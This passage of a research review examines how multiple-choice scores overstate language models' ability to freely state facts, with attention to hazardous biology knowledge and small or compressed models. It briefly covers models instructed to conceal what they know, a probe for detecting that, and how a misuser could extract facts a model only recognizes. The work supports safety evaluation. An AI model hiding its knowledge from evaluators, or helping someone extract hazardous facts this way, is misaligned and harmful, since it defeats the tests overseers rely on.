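In their instructions for grading free text, O'Brien and colleagues count it as a refusal when a model answers a different question and gives no useful information about the one asked. A search for set phrases such as "I cannot" would miss these refusals.

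Giving the model an "I don't know" option isn't enough to tell refusal from ignorance either. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a test that added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12% of the time. After two different attempts to remove the model's hazardous knowledge, the rates were 63% and 94%. Those choices could reflect ignorance or a learned habit of declining. The version that reached 94% also often wrote gibberish when it had to answer freely, so some of its missing answers may reflect damage to its ability to write.

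Another approach is to use a model's internal activity to identify which candidate answer it recognizes as correct. Dingeto (2026) tried this in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. In eight models instructed to hide what they knew, the method found the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it found the right answer only 28% to 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. After researchers removed the knowledge by further training, the rate fell to about the same level as for unknown questions.

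This could help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, but Dingeto tested deliberate concealment, not ordinary refusals. The main version also needs a list of candidate answers, so it detects hidden recognition rather than recall. Developers can measure recall more directly by asking the same open questions of a copy saved before refusal training. That copy may follow instructions less well, so they should also compare it with the final model on harmless questions.

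## What training and compression experiments show

The studies discussed so far tested finished models, and outsiders rarely know how often a given fact appeared in such a model's training data. Researchers have more control when they teach a model new facts or damage a model that already answers correctly. They can follow recognition and recall of the same fact over time. In most of these experiments, recognition appears earlier and lasts longer than recall.

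### Three rivals or every possible continuation

A model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than three others to pick it from four options, but it has to rank that answer above everything else it could say to write it. The table below gives invented probabilities for the question "What is the capital of Bhutan?" at three points in training. For simplicity, the example assumes that each city is a single token and that the model chooses the most probable option.

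| Possible answer | Among the options? | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thimphu (correct) | Yes | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Dhaka | Yes | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Colombo | Yes | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Malé | Yes | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Kathmandu | No | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Everything else combined | No | 61% | 39% | 21% |
| Picks the right option | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the right answer | | No | No | Yes |

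At the middle point, the model recognizes Thimphu but would write "Kathmandu". If the tester had offered Kathmandu as an option instead of Malé, the model would have failed the multiple-choice question too.

With $a_c$ as the correct answer, and leaving out the length adjustment, recognition requires

$$p(a_c\mid q)>p(a_i\mid q)\quad\text{for each of the three wrong options } a_i$$

while recall, if the model writes its most probable token at each step, requires

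$$p(a_c^{\,j}\mid q,a_c^{\,<j})>p(v\mid q,a_c^{\,<j})\quad\text{for every other token } v \text{ and every step } j$$

Qwen3-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, although only a few are plausible at each step. Getting a name right usually depends on the first token. After "Thim", for example, "phu" is almost certain. A longer answer can depend on several separate choices. A bread recipe needs the right flour, temperature and baking time, and a model that gets each right 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 51% of the time.

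*Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of models trained on artificial data, suggests how a model might reach the middle column. It reports that models first learn to restrict their answers to the right kind of word and only later learn which word belongs to which question. It also describes earlier work in which a model learned a fact through many small increases in probability, which faded unless the model was trained on the fact again. A fact that appears only a few times could therefore stay in the middle column or drop back to it.

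### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues taught eight instruction-tuned models 150 facts that couldn't have been in their earlier training data, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of them is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and fine-tuned the models on these. The models came from four families at two sizes each: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). The training text contained statements but no questions. The researchers tested the models with questions after every pass through it.

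Their generation measure is the average probability that a model gives the right answer to an open question, such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" Their verification measure combines two abilities, accepting a true claim and rejecting a false one:

$$U_V=(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accepts a true claim})+\alpha\,P(\text{rejects a false claim})$$

The researchers set $\alpha$, the share of false claims, to 0.5. They also asked both whether each claim was correct and whether it was incorrect, because a model that tends to agree would otherwise look knowledgeable. A model that has learned nothing but accepts every claim scores 50% on verification and about 0% on generation. The two scores therefore differ by about 50 points before any learning, and only verification above 50% counts as recognition.

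Models in all four families and at both sizes learned to verify facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, they verified facts well above chance while generating almost none of them. The order was the same in nearly every subject area and model, so it doesn't come from averaging over easy and hard topics. The training loss, the error that developers usually watch during training, could fall steadily while this gap opened and closed, so a developer can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether a model has moved from recognizing facts to recalling them.

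With enough training, the gap usually closed, and it closed faster in larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap when training ended. Its small size probably doesn't fully explain this, because the paper reports no lasting gap for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Training the Phi-4 models also worked only within a narrow range of settings, which the researchers think may be due to the large share of synthetic text in the models' original training.

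The verification test may have been easier than a WMDP question. The paper's examples of false claims pair an invented drug with a real disease such as malaria. The researchers avoided pairing two invented names at random because such a claim has no clear right answer. But a model could pass by learning that the invented names belong together, without learning which drug goes with which disease. A four-option test with three other invented drugs as the wrong answers would have been harder and might have narrowed the gap.

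An older experiment supports the same order with a stricter recognition test and much smaller models. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. The recognition test checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence it had seen than to a similar new one. In the hardest version, the two sentences differed by a single synonym. For recall, the model was given the first half of a sentence and had to write the rest.

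Almost all the models recognized the sentences with high accuracy after seeing them once, but most needed three exposures for near-perfect recall. After two exposures, the models that recalled best were typically the larger ones. These results are a best case because Orhan searched for the training settings that produced the strongest memory. He tested memory for exact wording, but a model can know a fact without remembering any sentence that states it.

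### Later training damages recall first

A model keeps training after it has learned a particular fact. Davidson and colleagues took models with different amounts of training on the invented facts and trained them further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

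Orhan found the same pattern in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its recall of the blog sentences fell steeply within about ten updates on news text, while its recognition of ordinary sentences fell much less. A version of GPT-J with only brief earlier training behaved similarly, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to models late in their training. But even after 100,000 updates, the model could still recall some of the original sentences almost perfectly.

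When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact by rewriting the training sentences with a new answer, the models began to give the new answer and almost never produced the old one. But they still accepted both answers as correct. A developer who tried to overwrite a hazardous fact this way could conclude from a recognition test that the attempt had failed, even though the model no longer stated the fact.

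Fine-tuning a model for a specific job can also make its free answers worse without lowering its multiple-choice scores. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on medical exam questions and then tested them on general knowledge. The trivia questions had no answer options, and a reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

| Model | Non-medical MMLU, before | After | Trivia, before | After |
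|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.3% | 73.8% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.7% | 67.5% | 30.6% | 1.0% |

MMLU and the trivia set contain different questions, but the researchers also tested matched facts in both formats. Exact-match accuracy on free-answer questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

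After fine-tuning, the models could still recall many of the facts that they seemed only able to recognize. The researchers examined 300 questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. Of the incorrect replies, 77.3% were too long or in the wrong format. Adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers. The medical training text gave an explanation with each answer, which may have taught the models to write more than the trivia test allowed. The 3-billion-parameter model's fall to 1% is therefore poor evidence that small models lose recall more easily. On a looser score based on shared words, it fell from 39.1 to 13.6, a large drop but far from a total one.

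### Pruning a model that knew the answer

Compression can also separate recognition from production. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights, the numbers it learned in training. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B with the WANDA method, which keeps the weights that seem to matter most and doesn't retrain the model. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages, because the same pruning does little harm in English but much more in languages such as Swahili.

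The researchers counted the questions that the full model answered correctly both as multiple choice and in writing, but that the pruned model answered correctly only as multiple choice.

| Language | Recognized but no longer produced |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

The multiple-choice test compared the probabilities of the four answer texts. This is closer to cloze scoring than to letter scoring, so the result is also evidence that cloze scores can overstate recall. Making the wrong options more similar to the right answer barely changed the result.

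The right answers usually dropped only a little in rank. On questions that the pruned model recognized but couldn't answer in writing, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible tokens. On questions that the full model had already failed, the median rank was 17. The pruned model's results were evidently close to the middle column of the Bhutan table, with a few answers that weren't among the listed options ranked ahead of the right one.

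Sampling recovered some of these answers. In a subset of 900 questions, the pruned model failed 560 when it gave its most probable answer, but ten random samples contained the right answer for 30.2% of those. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, while the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A tester who looked at one answer per question would conclude that pruning had removed knowledge, even though a user who drew ten samples could get a right answer to nearly as many questions as before. That user would still need some way to tell which answer was right.

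As with the medical fine-tuning, some of the apparent loss of recall seems to be trouble with the expected form of the answer. In the paper's example, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The full model answers "Around 1427", and the pruned model answers "the 15th century", which is true but less precise. The pruned model's answer counts as wrong because it doesn't contain the reference text. Adding one solved example to the prompt also narrowed the accuracy gap between the full and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

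**A more serious limit is that each question came with a passage in which the model could usually find the answer, so the experiment doesn't test pure recall.** Ten samples may recover an answer simply because the model copies different phrases from the passage, which wouldn't help with a fact that isn't in the prompt. The experiment shows that pruning can damage a model's ability to write an answer more than its ability to choose one, but not how many memorized facts would survive.

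Wen and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in Mistral-7B-Instruct (38.7% of questions, averaged over languages) and in the smaller Phi-3-mini (49.6%). But pruning the smaller Qwen3 models damaged recognition as well (see the next section). The researchers didn't test quantization, the more common way to fit a model on a phone.

In another test, the model saw candidate answers and then wrote its own reply. Accuracy was 46.9% without candidates, 42.2% with three wrong ones and 75.8% when the list included the right answer. Seeing the right answer therefore helps greatly even when the model writes its own reply.

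### Medical knowledge in three formats

The medical models that Rathi and Radford trained, described earlier, offer a comparison on a subject closer to hazardous biology. The researchers filtered the training text by removing either whole documents or only the medical tokens within documents. For the free answers, they asked the models questions that people commonly search for, such as how adults get botulism. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to judge whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct.

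The letter, cloze and free-answer tests all showed that filtering had removed medical knowledge. Removing tokens generally did more damage than removing documents. In free answers, the token-filtered models were correct far less often than the unfiltered model and about three to four times less likely to be relevant or coherent. They could still use medical words, but almost always wrongly; one model called bone cysts a type of bacteria.

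This agreement is reassuring for a developer who wants to know whether filtering worked, but it provides little information about the recognition-recall gap. The exams and the open questions covered different facts. The researchers also used a different version of each model for each format. Letter scoring used a version trained on multiple-choice questions, free answers used one trained on conversations, and cloze scoring used one with neither kind of training. Subtracting one score from another would therefore mix differences in facts and training with any difference between recognition and recall.

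The model trained without medical documents shows why the choice of questions matters. It scored near chance on the medical exams, yet its free answers to common health questions worsened much less than those of the token-filtered models. The exam questions were presumably harder than the health questions. A model that scores at chance on a difficult multiple-choice test may still give useful answers about the subject.

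### What carries over to rare, hazardous facts

Many hazardous facts are probably rare in training text, especially specialised ones that appear in only a few papers. If the invented-fact experiments are a good guide, a small model would often recognize such facts without being able to state them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in training. Both factors make rare facts harder for a small model to recall.

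The most direct evidence on rarity comes from large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the source, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. These models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall was often more than 25 points lower for rare facts.

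The definitions exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once in either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Smaller models also store fewer facts, so more of their wrong answers on rare facts may occur because they never stored the fact.

The wording of the source text also affects recall. *Facts in Stats* describes experiments in which models could recall a fact in answer to a question only if the training text had stated it in several different phrasings. Davidson and colleagues supplied ten phrasings, all short and explicit, and expect the gap to be at least as large with ordinary text. Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble when a question reversed the order of the source. For example, a model trained on a text saying that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club might fail to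 name the band that played its first gig there. In multiple-choice tests, the models were no worse at recognizing the answers to reversed questions than to questions in the original order. If a hazardous fact appears in only one paper, in one order, a multiple-choice score could considerably overstate how reliably a small model can state it.

A user may still be able to get a fact from a model that only recognizes it. In the Wikipedia study, models that reasoned before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found almost no benefit from more reasoning when they asked large commercial models for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The two results may be compatible, because Davidson's team compared low with medium reasoning effort instead of turning reasoning on and off, and reasoning can hardly help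 a model recall a lottery number. A developer should at least run the free-answer test with reasoning turned on.

Recognition can also help someone who has already narrowed the possibilities. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Given one correct score and one wrong score for the same game, the model would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. A misuser with a short list of possible answers could use a model in the same way.

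Someone without a list of answer choices could ask the model for ten answers and then ask it which is correct. This would be harder than an ordinary multiple-choice question, because the list would contain the mistakes the model makes most often. Davidson's team defined a measure for this kind of self-checking but did not test whether it helps a model choose among several of its own answers. Nobody appears to have tried this method with a small model on WMDP.

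None of these experiments measured recognition and free recall of the same hazardous facts. The invented facts were short names, whereas many WMDP answers are whole clauses. The researchers also taught the invented facts by fine-tuning a finished model instead of scattering them through its original training. A safer test could use invented technical facts with longer answers, so that the models learn nothing dangerous. Researchers could mix some of these facts once, and others a hundred times, into the training text of models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They could then test each fact in three formats: multiple choice answered by letter, cloze and free text. They would learn how many exposures a model of each size needs before it can state a fact that it recognizes.

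## Whether the gap widens as models shrink

A small model probably has to see a fact more often than a large one does before it can recognize it, and more often still before it can state it. The gap between recognition and recall may therefore widen as models shrink, but only up to a point, because a small enough model won't recognize the fact either, leaving no gap. The answer also depends on whether one measures the gap in points or as a ratio.

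### Points and ratios can disagree

An invented example shows how. Suppose a test covers facts that all appear at least 100 times in the training text. A tenth of them appear at least 1,000 times and a hundredth at least 10,000 times, so the share that appears at least $x$ times is $\min(1, 100/x)$. A model recognizes a fact after $10s$ exposures and recalls it after $100s$, where $s$ is 1 for a large model and grows as models shrink. The two scores are then

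$$\text{recognition}=\min\left(1,\frac{10}{s}\right)\qquad \text{recall}=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

| $s$ | Recognition | Recall | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest model) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 67 | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 33% | 3.3% | 30 | 10 |
| 100 (smallest model) | 10% | 1% | 9 | 10 |

As models shrink, the gap widens by 90 points from $s$ = 1 to $s$ = 10, then narrows by 81 points from $s$ = 10 to $s$ = 100. Two developers who each compared a different one of these pairs would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right about their own models. The ratio rises from 1 to 10 between the first two sizes and stays at 10 for the third.

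The ratio is more useful for estimating recall from a multiple-choice score alone. At both $s$ = 10 and $s$ = 100, the model can state one in ten of the facts it recognizes. The gap in points is more useful for judging by how many answers the recognition score overstates recall on a particular test. The ratio becomes unreliable when recall is close to zero, because a few lucky or badly graded answers can halve it.

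The ratio levels off in this example only because both thresholds grow by the same factor. If small models had extra trouble with recall, so that the recall threshold grew as $100s^{1.5}$, recall at $s$ = 100 would be 0.1% and the ratio would be 100. The claim that small models store rare facts only well enough to recognize them describes this second case, and a gap that widens in percentage points over some range of sizes isn't enough to establish it.

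### A gap that guessing widens

The evidence that looks most like widening comes from commercial models. Davidson and colleagues compared three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, whose smaller versions are distilled. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they tested the models on 100 closing values of the S&P 500 share index, 50 basketball scores and 40 lottery draws. The recognition score again averages how often a model accepted correct values and how often it rejected altered ones, so guessing earns 50%.

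The last two columns of the table apply the usual correction for guessing, which here means doubling the score and subtracting 100%.

| Model | Recall | Recognition | Gap in points | Recognition, corrected | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 46% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 26% | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 66% | 1 |
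| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 64% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 34% | −2 |

In both families, the uncorrected gap is larger in the smaller models. But guessing alone produces an uncorrected gap of 50 points, so the gap tends to grow as models know less, even if recall doesn't decline faster than recognition. After correction for guessing, the gap no longer widens as models shrink, and the ratio of recognition to recall stays close to 1 in every model except Nano, for which the ratio is meaningless.

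The corrected figures average over very different subjects and years, so they don't rule out a gap in these models. On basketball games from around 2013, for example, GPT-5.4's corrected recognition score was 18 points higher than its recall score. Other facts must offset this in the average. Index values probably do, since the altered value was within 2% of the true one, and a model could know the right number fairly well and still accept the altered one.

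GPT-5.4 Nano got no recall questions right in any of the three subjects. It declined most of the lottery questions but only some of the others, so refusals can't account for all of its zeros. It never declined to judge a supplied value, but it accepted only 49% of the right ones and rejected only 29% of the altered ones, which is worse than guessing. Giving a verdict therefore shouldn't count as recognition, though a user could easily mistake it for knowledge.

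Some of the recognition that remains in the smaller Gemini models also seems to be a tendency to agree. From the largest model to the smallest, acceptance of correct values fell only from 82% to 78%, while rejection of altered values fell from 83% to 56%. More reasoning made this worse in OpenAI's models. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 91% of correct values, up from 71%, but its rejection of altered values dropped from 54% to 43%. A four-option test removes most of this problem because a model can't agree with all four options at once. For that reason alone, tests that ask a model to accept or reject a single value are a poor guide to how WMDP scores change with size.

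One finding from this comparison that does carry over is that the largest version could also recall almost every fact the smaller versions could. Shrinking a model by distillation seems to remove the facts it knows least well, as the invented example assumes, rather than swap one set of facts for another. However, neither company publishes parameter counts, and Google also stores Flash Lite's weights at 4-bit precision, so the versions differ in more than size.

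### Small models also learn fewer facts

A model can't have a gap on a fact it never learned, and small models fail to learn many facts. Calderon and colleagues tested four Gemma 3 models, among others, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The share of facts a model had not stored was 23% at 27 billion parameters, 35% at 12 billion, 57% at 4 billion and 85% at 1 billion. Missing facts explained 42% of the largest model's failures, even when it could reason first, and 87% of the smallest model's. The remaining failures were on facts the model had stored but couldn't recall, so recall problems account for a larger share of failures in larger models.

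A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it from the text that led up to it, typically about 100 words, without seeing the answer. This is closer to recall with a very generous hint than to recognition. A model might well pick the right answer from four without being able to complete the passage, so the 1-billion-parameter model could recognize many more facts than the 14% it had stored.

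Rarity also reduced storage much more in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model than in the strongest commercial models.

Recall on its own improves steadily with model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 dense models (which use every parameter for every token), with 1 to 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A verification service checked each reference against bibliographic databases, a language model judged its relevance, and the two results together gave a quality score from 0 to 1. Average quality rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 79% of the differences between models.

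The researchers then fitted a curve that also takes the topic into account:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the curve gives a quality of 0.26 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for a 1-billion-parameter model. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives 0.04 and 0.01.

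The two slopes imply that a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a topic with about 1,600 times as many works to do equally well. That number is sensitive to small changes in the fit. It also doesn't measure how many more times each fact must be repeated, because new papers mostly add new facts instead of restating old ones. Still, it suggests that $s$ in the invented example could rise quickly as models shrink.

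Small models also tend to recall famous works. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. At the bottom of the range, Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

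The curve explains only 60% of the variation across models and topics, and two models of the same size can differ in quality by as much as 0.23. Smith also co-founded the verification service, which his four co-authors checked. It agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed an invented reference, so its mistakes would make recall look slightly too low. The study has no recognition test, so Smith and colleagues can show that recall falls in small models but not that it falls faster than recognition.

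When small models are pruned, recognition can fall as fast as free recall. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To compare the two formats fairly, they divided the accuracy a model lost on each by the most it could have lost. By this measure, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 21% on written answers and 5% on multiple choice. The smaller models lost at least as much on multiple choice as on written answers. Recognition held up clearly better than recall only in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

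The researchers hypothesize that a larger model stores the same information in several places, so pruning weakens an answer without removing it, while a small model has no spare copy. They do not claim that the Qwen3 result is a general rule about size. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved like the larger Qwen3 models.

The result is also weaker evidence about small models than it may seem, because it measures only what pruning adds to the gap. An intact 0.6-billion-parameter model could have a wide gap that pruning leaves unchanged. Since the prompts included a passage with the answer, much of the loss in both formats may be in reading rather than memory. For someone compressing a model to fit a phone, the fairly narrow lesson is that a multiple-choice test is more likely to miss the damage in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

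### Getting facts out of a small model

Small models learn fewer facts, but they might also have more trouble stating those they do learn. In this table comparing Gemma 3 models, a fact counts as known if the model could answer four questions about it without reasoning first and without being given a passage or answer options.

| Gemma 3 model | Stored | Known | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
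| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.8% | 39.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.8% | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.5% | 32.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.3 | 14 |

As the models get smaller, the difference in points barely changes at first and then shrinks to a third of its size, while the ratio rises at every step. The largest model could state about half of the facts it had stored, and the smallest could state one in fourteen. The two measures diverge as they did in the invented example, except that here the ratio shows no sign of levelling off.

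The ratio for the smallest model is imprecise because 1.0% is only about 19 facts. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 24. The treatment of unclear answers makes little difference, since all three methods the researchers tried give a ratio of 14 to 16.

A larger problem is that the definitions are uneven. A fact counts as "stored" after one success in two tasks but as "known" only after four in four, so the ratio would rise as models shrink even if small models had no special trouble with recall. If a model got 90% of every kind of question right, with each result independent of the others, 99% of the facts would count as stored and 66% as known, a ratio of 1.5. At 50%, the figures would be 75% and 6%, a ratio of 12. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. Average accuracy on single questions would still be a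 much fairer way to compare sizes.

Reasoning did little to help the small Gemma models. Of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't state directly, step-by-step reasoning recovered about 21% at 27 billion parameters, 18% at 12 billion, 11% at 4 billion and 4% at 1 billion. The commercial models that recovered far more had training in reasoning, which Gemma 3 lacks. A newer small model with such training might therefore do better than the Gemma figures suggest.

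Calderon and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice versions of their questions, but they analysed the results by model size mainly for facts that each model had already stored. This excludes facts that a model can recognize but not complete from their source, where a small model's gap might be widest. Each Gemma model's scores on all 2,150 facts in both formats would be the closest thing to a direct test on harmless material.

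*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares naming with multiple choice for vocabulary, across 14 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a definition and asked for the word, counting a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts. They then tested recognition by showing the word with three others, in four different orders, and required the right choice in at least three. Most of the 1,503 English words were rare.

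The table shows the four model families that the researchers tested at more than one size. The third column gives the share of the 1,503 words that a model recognized but never named. The last column divides the number of those words by the number that the model neither recognized nor named.

| Model | Never named | Recognized but never named | Recognized failures per unrecognized failure |
|---|---|---|---|
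| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.7% | 16.8% | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 21.4% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.7% | 22.0% | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 26.3% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5% | 12.4% | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 19.4% | 7.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 24.2% | 12.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.2% | 29.6% | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 19.9% | 17.6% | 10.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 23.6% | 20.3% | 9.8 |

Within every family, the smaller model has more words that it recognizes but can't name, so the gap in points widens as these models shrink. If a model recognizes every word it can name, the ratio of recognition to recall also rises, from about 1.2 in Qwen2.5-72B to 1.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. The last column, which gives the proportion of a model's failures that involve words it partly knows, shows no steady trend and seems to depend more on the family than on the size.

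The recognition test probably overstates what the models know. A model can use the definition to pick the best of four words without remembering the right one. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well, four of the models consistently chose the replacement on 29% to 41% of the English items. The rate was no lower in the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, so this flaw is unlikely to have caused the trend with size.

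In a second round of attempts, the models recovered 11% of the English words they had missed, or 62% when given the word's first letter. But a similar hint recovered only 2% of the answers when the researchers tried it on 300 questions that weren't about vocabulary. Finding a word for a definition may be an unusual kind of recall, and Xia and colleagues tested no model below 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show what happens to technical facts in phone-sized models.

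### How rarity changes the pattern

Most of these findings are compatible once we account for how common the facts are. In the invented example, the models at $s$ = 1 and $s$ = 10 can state a fact that appears 2,000 times in the training text, while the model at $s$ = 100 can only recognize it. If a fact appears 200 times, the largest model can state it, the middle one can only recognize it, and the smallest can do neither. A test of common facts will therefore show a gap that opens as models shrink, while a test of rarer facts will show one that appears in mid-sized models and closes again in the smallest.

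The vocabulary study looks like the first case, since its models recognized nearly all of the words and differed mainly in how many they could name. The Gemma results look more like the second, because the 1-billion-parameter model had stored too little to leave many facts that it could recognize but not recall. The invented-fact experiments controlled exposure directly, and in them the gap also opened after a few exposures to a fact and usually closed after many more.

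The pattern doesn't depend on the example's particular numbers. Suppose that recall follows an S-shaped curve like the one for scholarly references, $\sigma(z)$, and that recognition follows the same curve with 2 added to $z$, $\sigma(z+2)$. For a large model at $z$ = 2, recognition is 98% and recall is 88%, a gap of 10 points and a ratio of 1.1. At $z$ = −1, they are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points and a ratio of 2.7. For a small model at $z$ = −4, they are 12% and 1.8%, so the gap is again 10 points but the ratio is 6.6. The ratio would approach 7.4 in still smaller models. Nobody has shown that recognition follows such a curve, but if it did, adding any positive constant to $z$ would make the gap in points rise and then fall as models shrink.

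The position of WMDP's biology questions on the curve is less certain. Recognition has clearly not collapsed at 1.5 billion parameters, because Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct scored about as high on them as Gemma 3 4B Instruct. If recall of these facts falls as models shrink, as it does for scholarly references, the gap should still be widening, both in points and as a ratio, somewhere between 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The gap in points should start to shrink only in models small enough that their multiple-choice scores fall towards chance.

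The idea that the gap widens as models shrink is a prediction, and the little evidence from WMDP itself is ambiguous. Gemma 3 4B lost a larger share of its score than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when O'Brien and colleagues hid the answer options, but the two models differ in much more than size. The Qwen3 models' cloze scores on harmless exam questions showed no trend toward larger losses in smaller models, though cloze scoring could miss a decline in free recall.

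A single average for the whole benchmark may also hide how the gap varies between questions, which presumably range from textbook biology to details that appear in a few papers. A small model might recall much of the textbook material and fail to recognize most of the obscure details, so that multiple choice overstates its recall mainly on questions between these extremes. Sorting the questions by how often their key terms appear in a public training set would test this.

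### What a direct test would need

These five studies tested models on sports scores, encyclopedia facts, reading passages, references and vocabulary. None of them used the same hazardous questions in both formats across a matched family of model sizes, so the idea that the recognition-recall gap on hazardous knowledge widens in small models is an inference from other subjects.

The choice of model family would matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues list 4 trillion training tokens for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 12 trillion for the 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model probably saw each fact less often and also had less room to store it, so part of the decline in the Gemma results may be due to exposure rather than size. Qwen3's 4- and 14-billion-parameter models were both trained on 36 trillion tokens, which makes that family a better choice, although its smaller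 models were also trained on the outputs of larger ones.

The ratio would be hard to measure precisely in the smallest models because they may be able to state very few answers. Suppose a model recognizes, after correction for guessing, 20% of the answers to the 1,076 biology questions that still make sense without their options, and can state 2%. The true ratio is 10, but 2% is only about 22 answers, and chance variation in that number alone could move the measured ratio anywhere between about 7 and 17.

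Grading mistakes could distort the ratio more. An automatic grader with the error rates that Feng and colleagues found for one grader of trivia answers would accept about 46 of this model's answers, and 28 of those would be wrong. Measured recall would be 4.3% instead of 2%, and the ratio would fall from 10 to less than 5. Such errors could hide a real widening in the smallest models unless a biologist checked the 46 accepted answers, which would take an afternoon.

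## From single facts to usable technical detail

Even careful grading of free answers measures only whether a model knows single facts. A laboratory procedure depends on many facts at once, such as quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps, and one wrong detail can ruin it. A model can therefore do fairly well on separate questions and still fail to produce a working procedure.

### How errors compound

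Suppose a procedure has $n$ details that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability $a$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole procedure right is $a^n$.

| Accuracy on each detail | 5 details | 10 details | 20 details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
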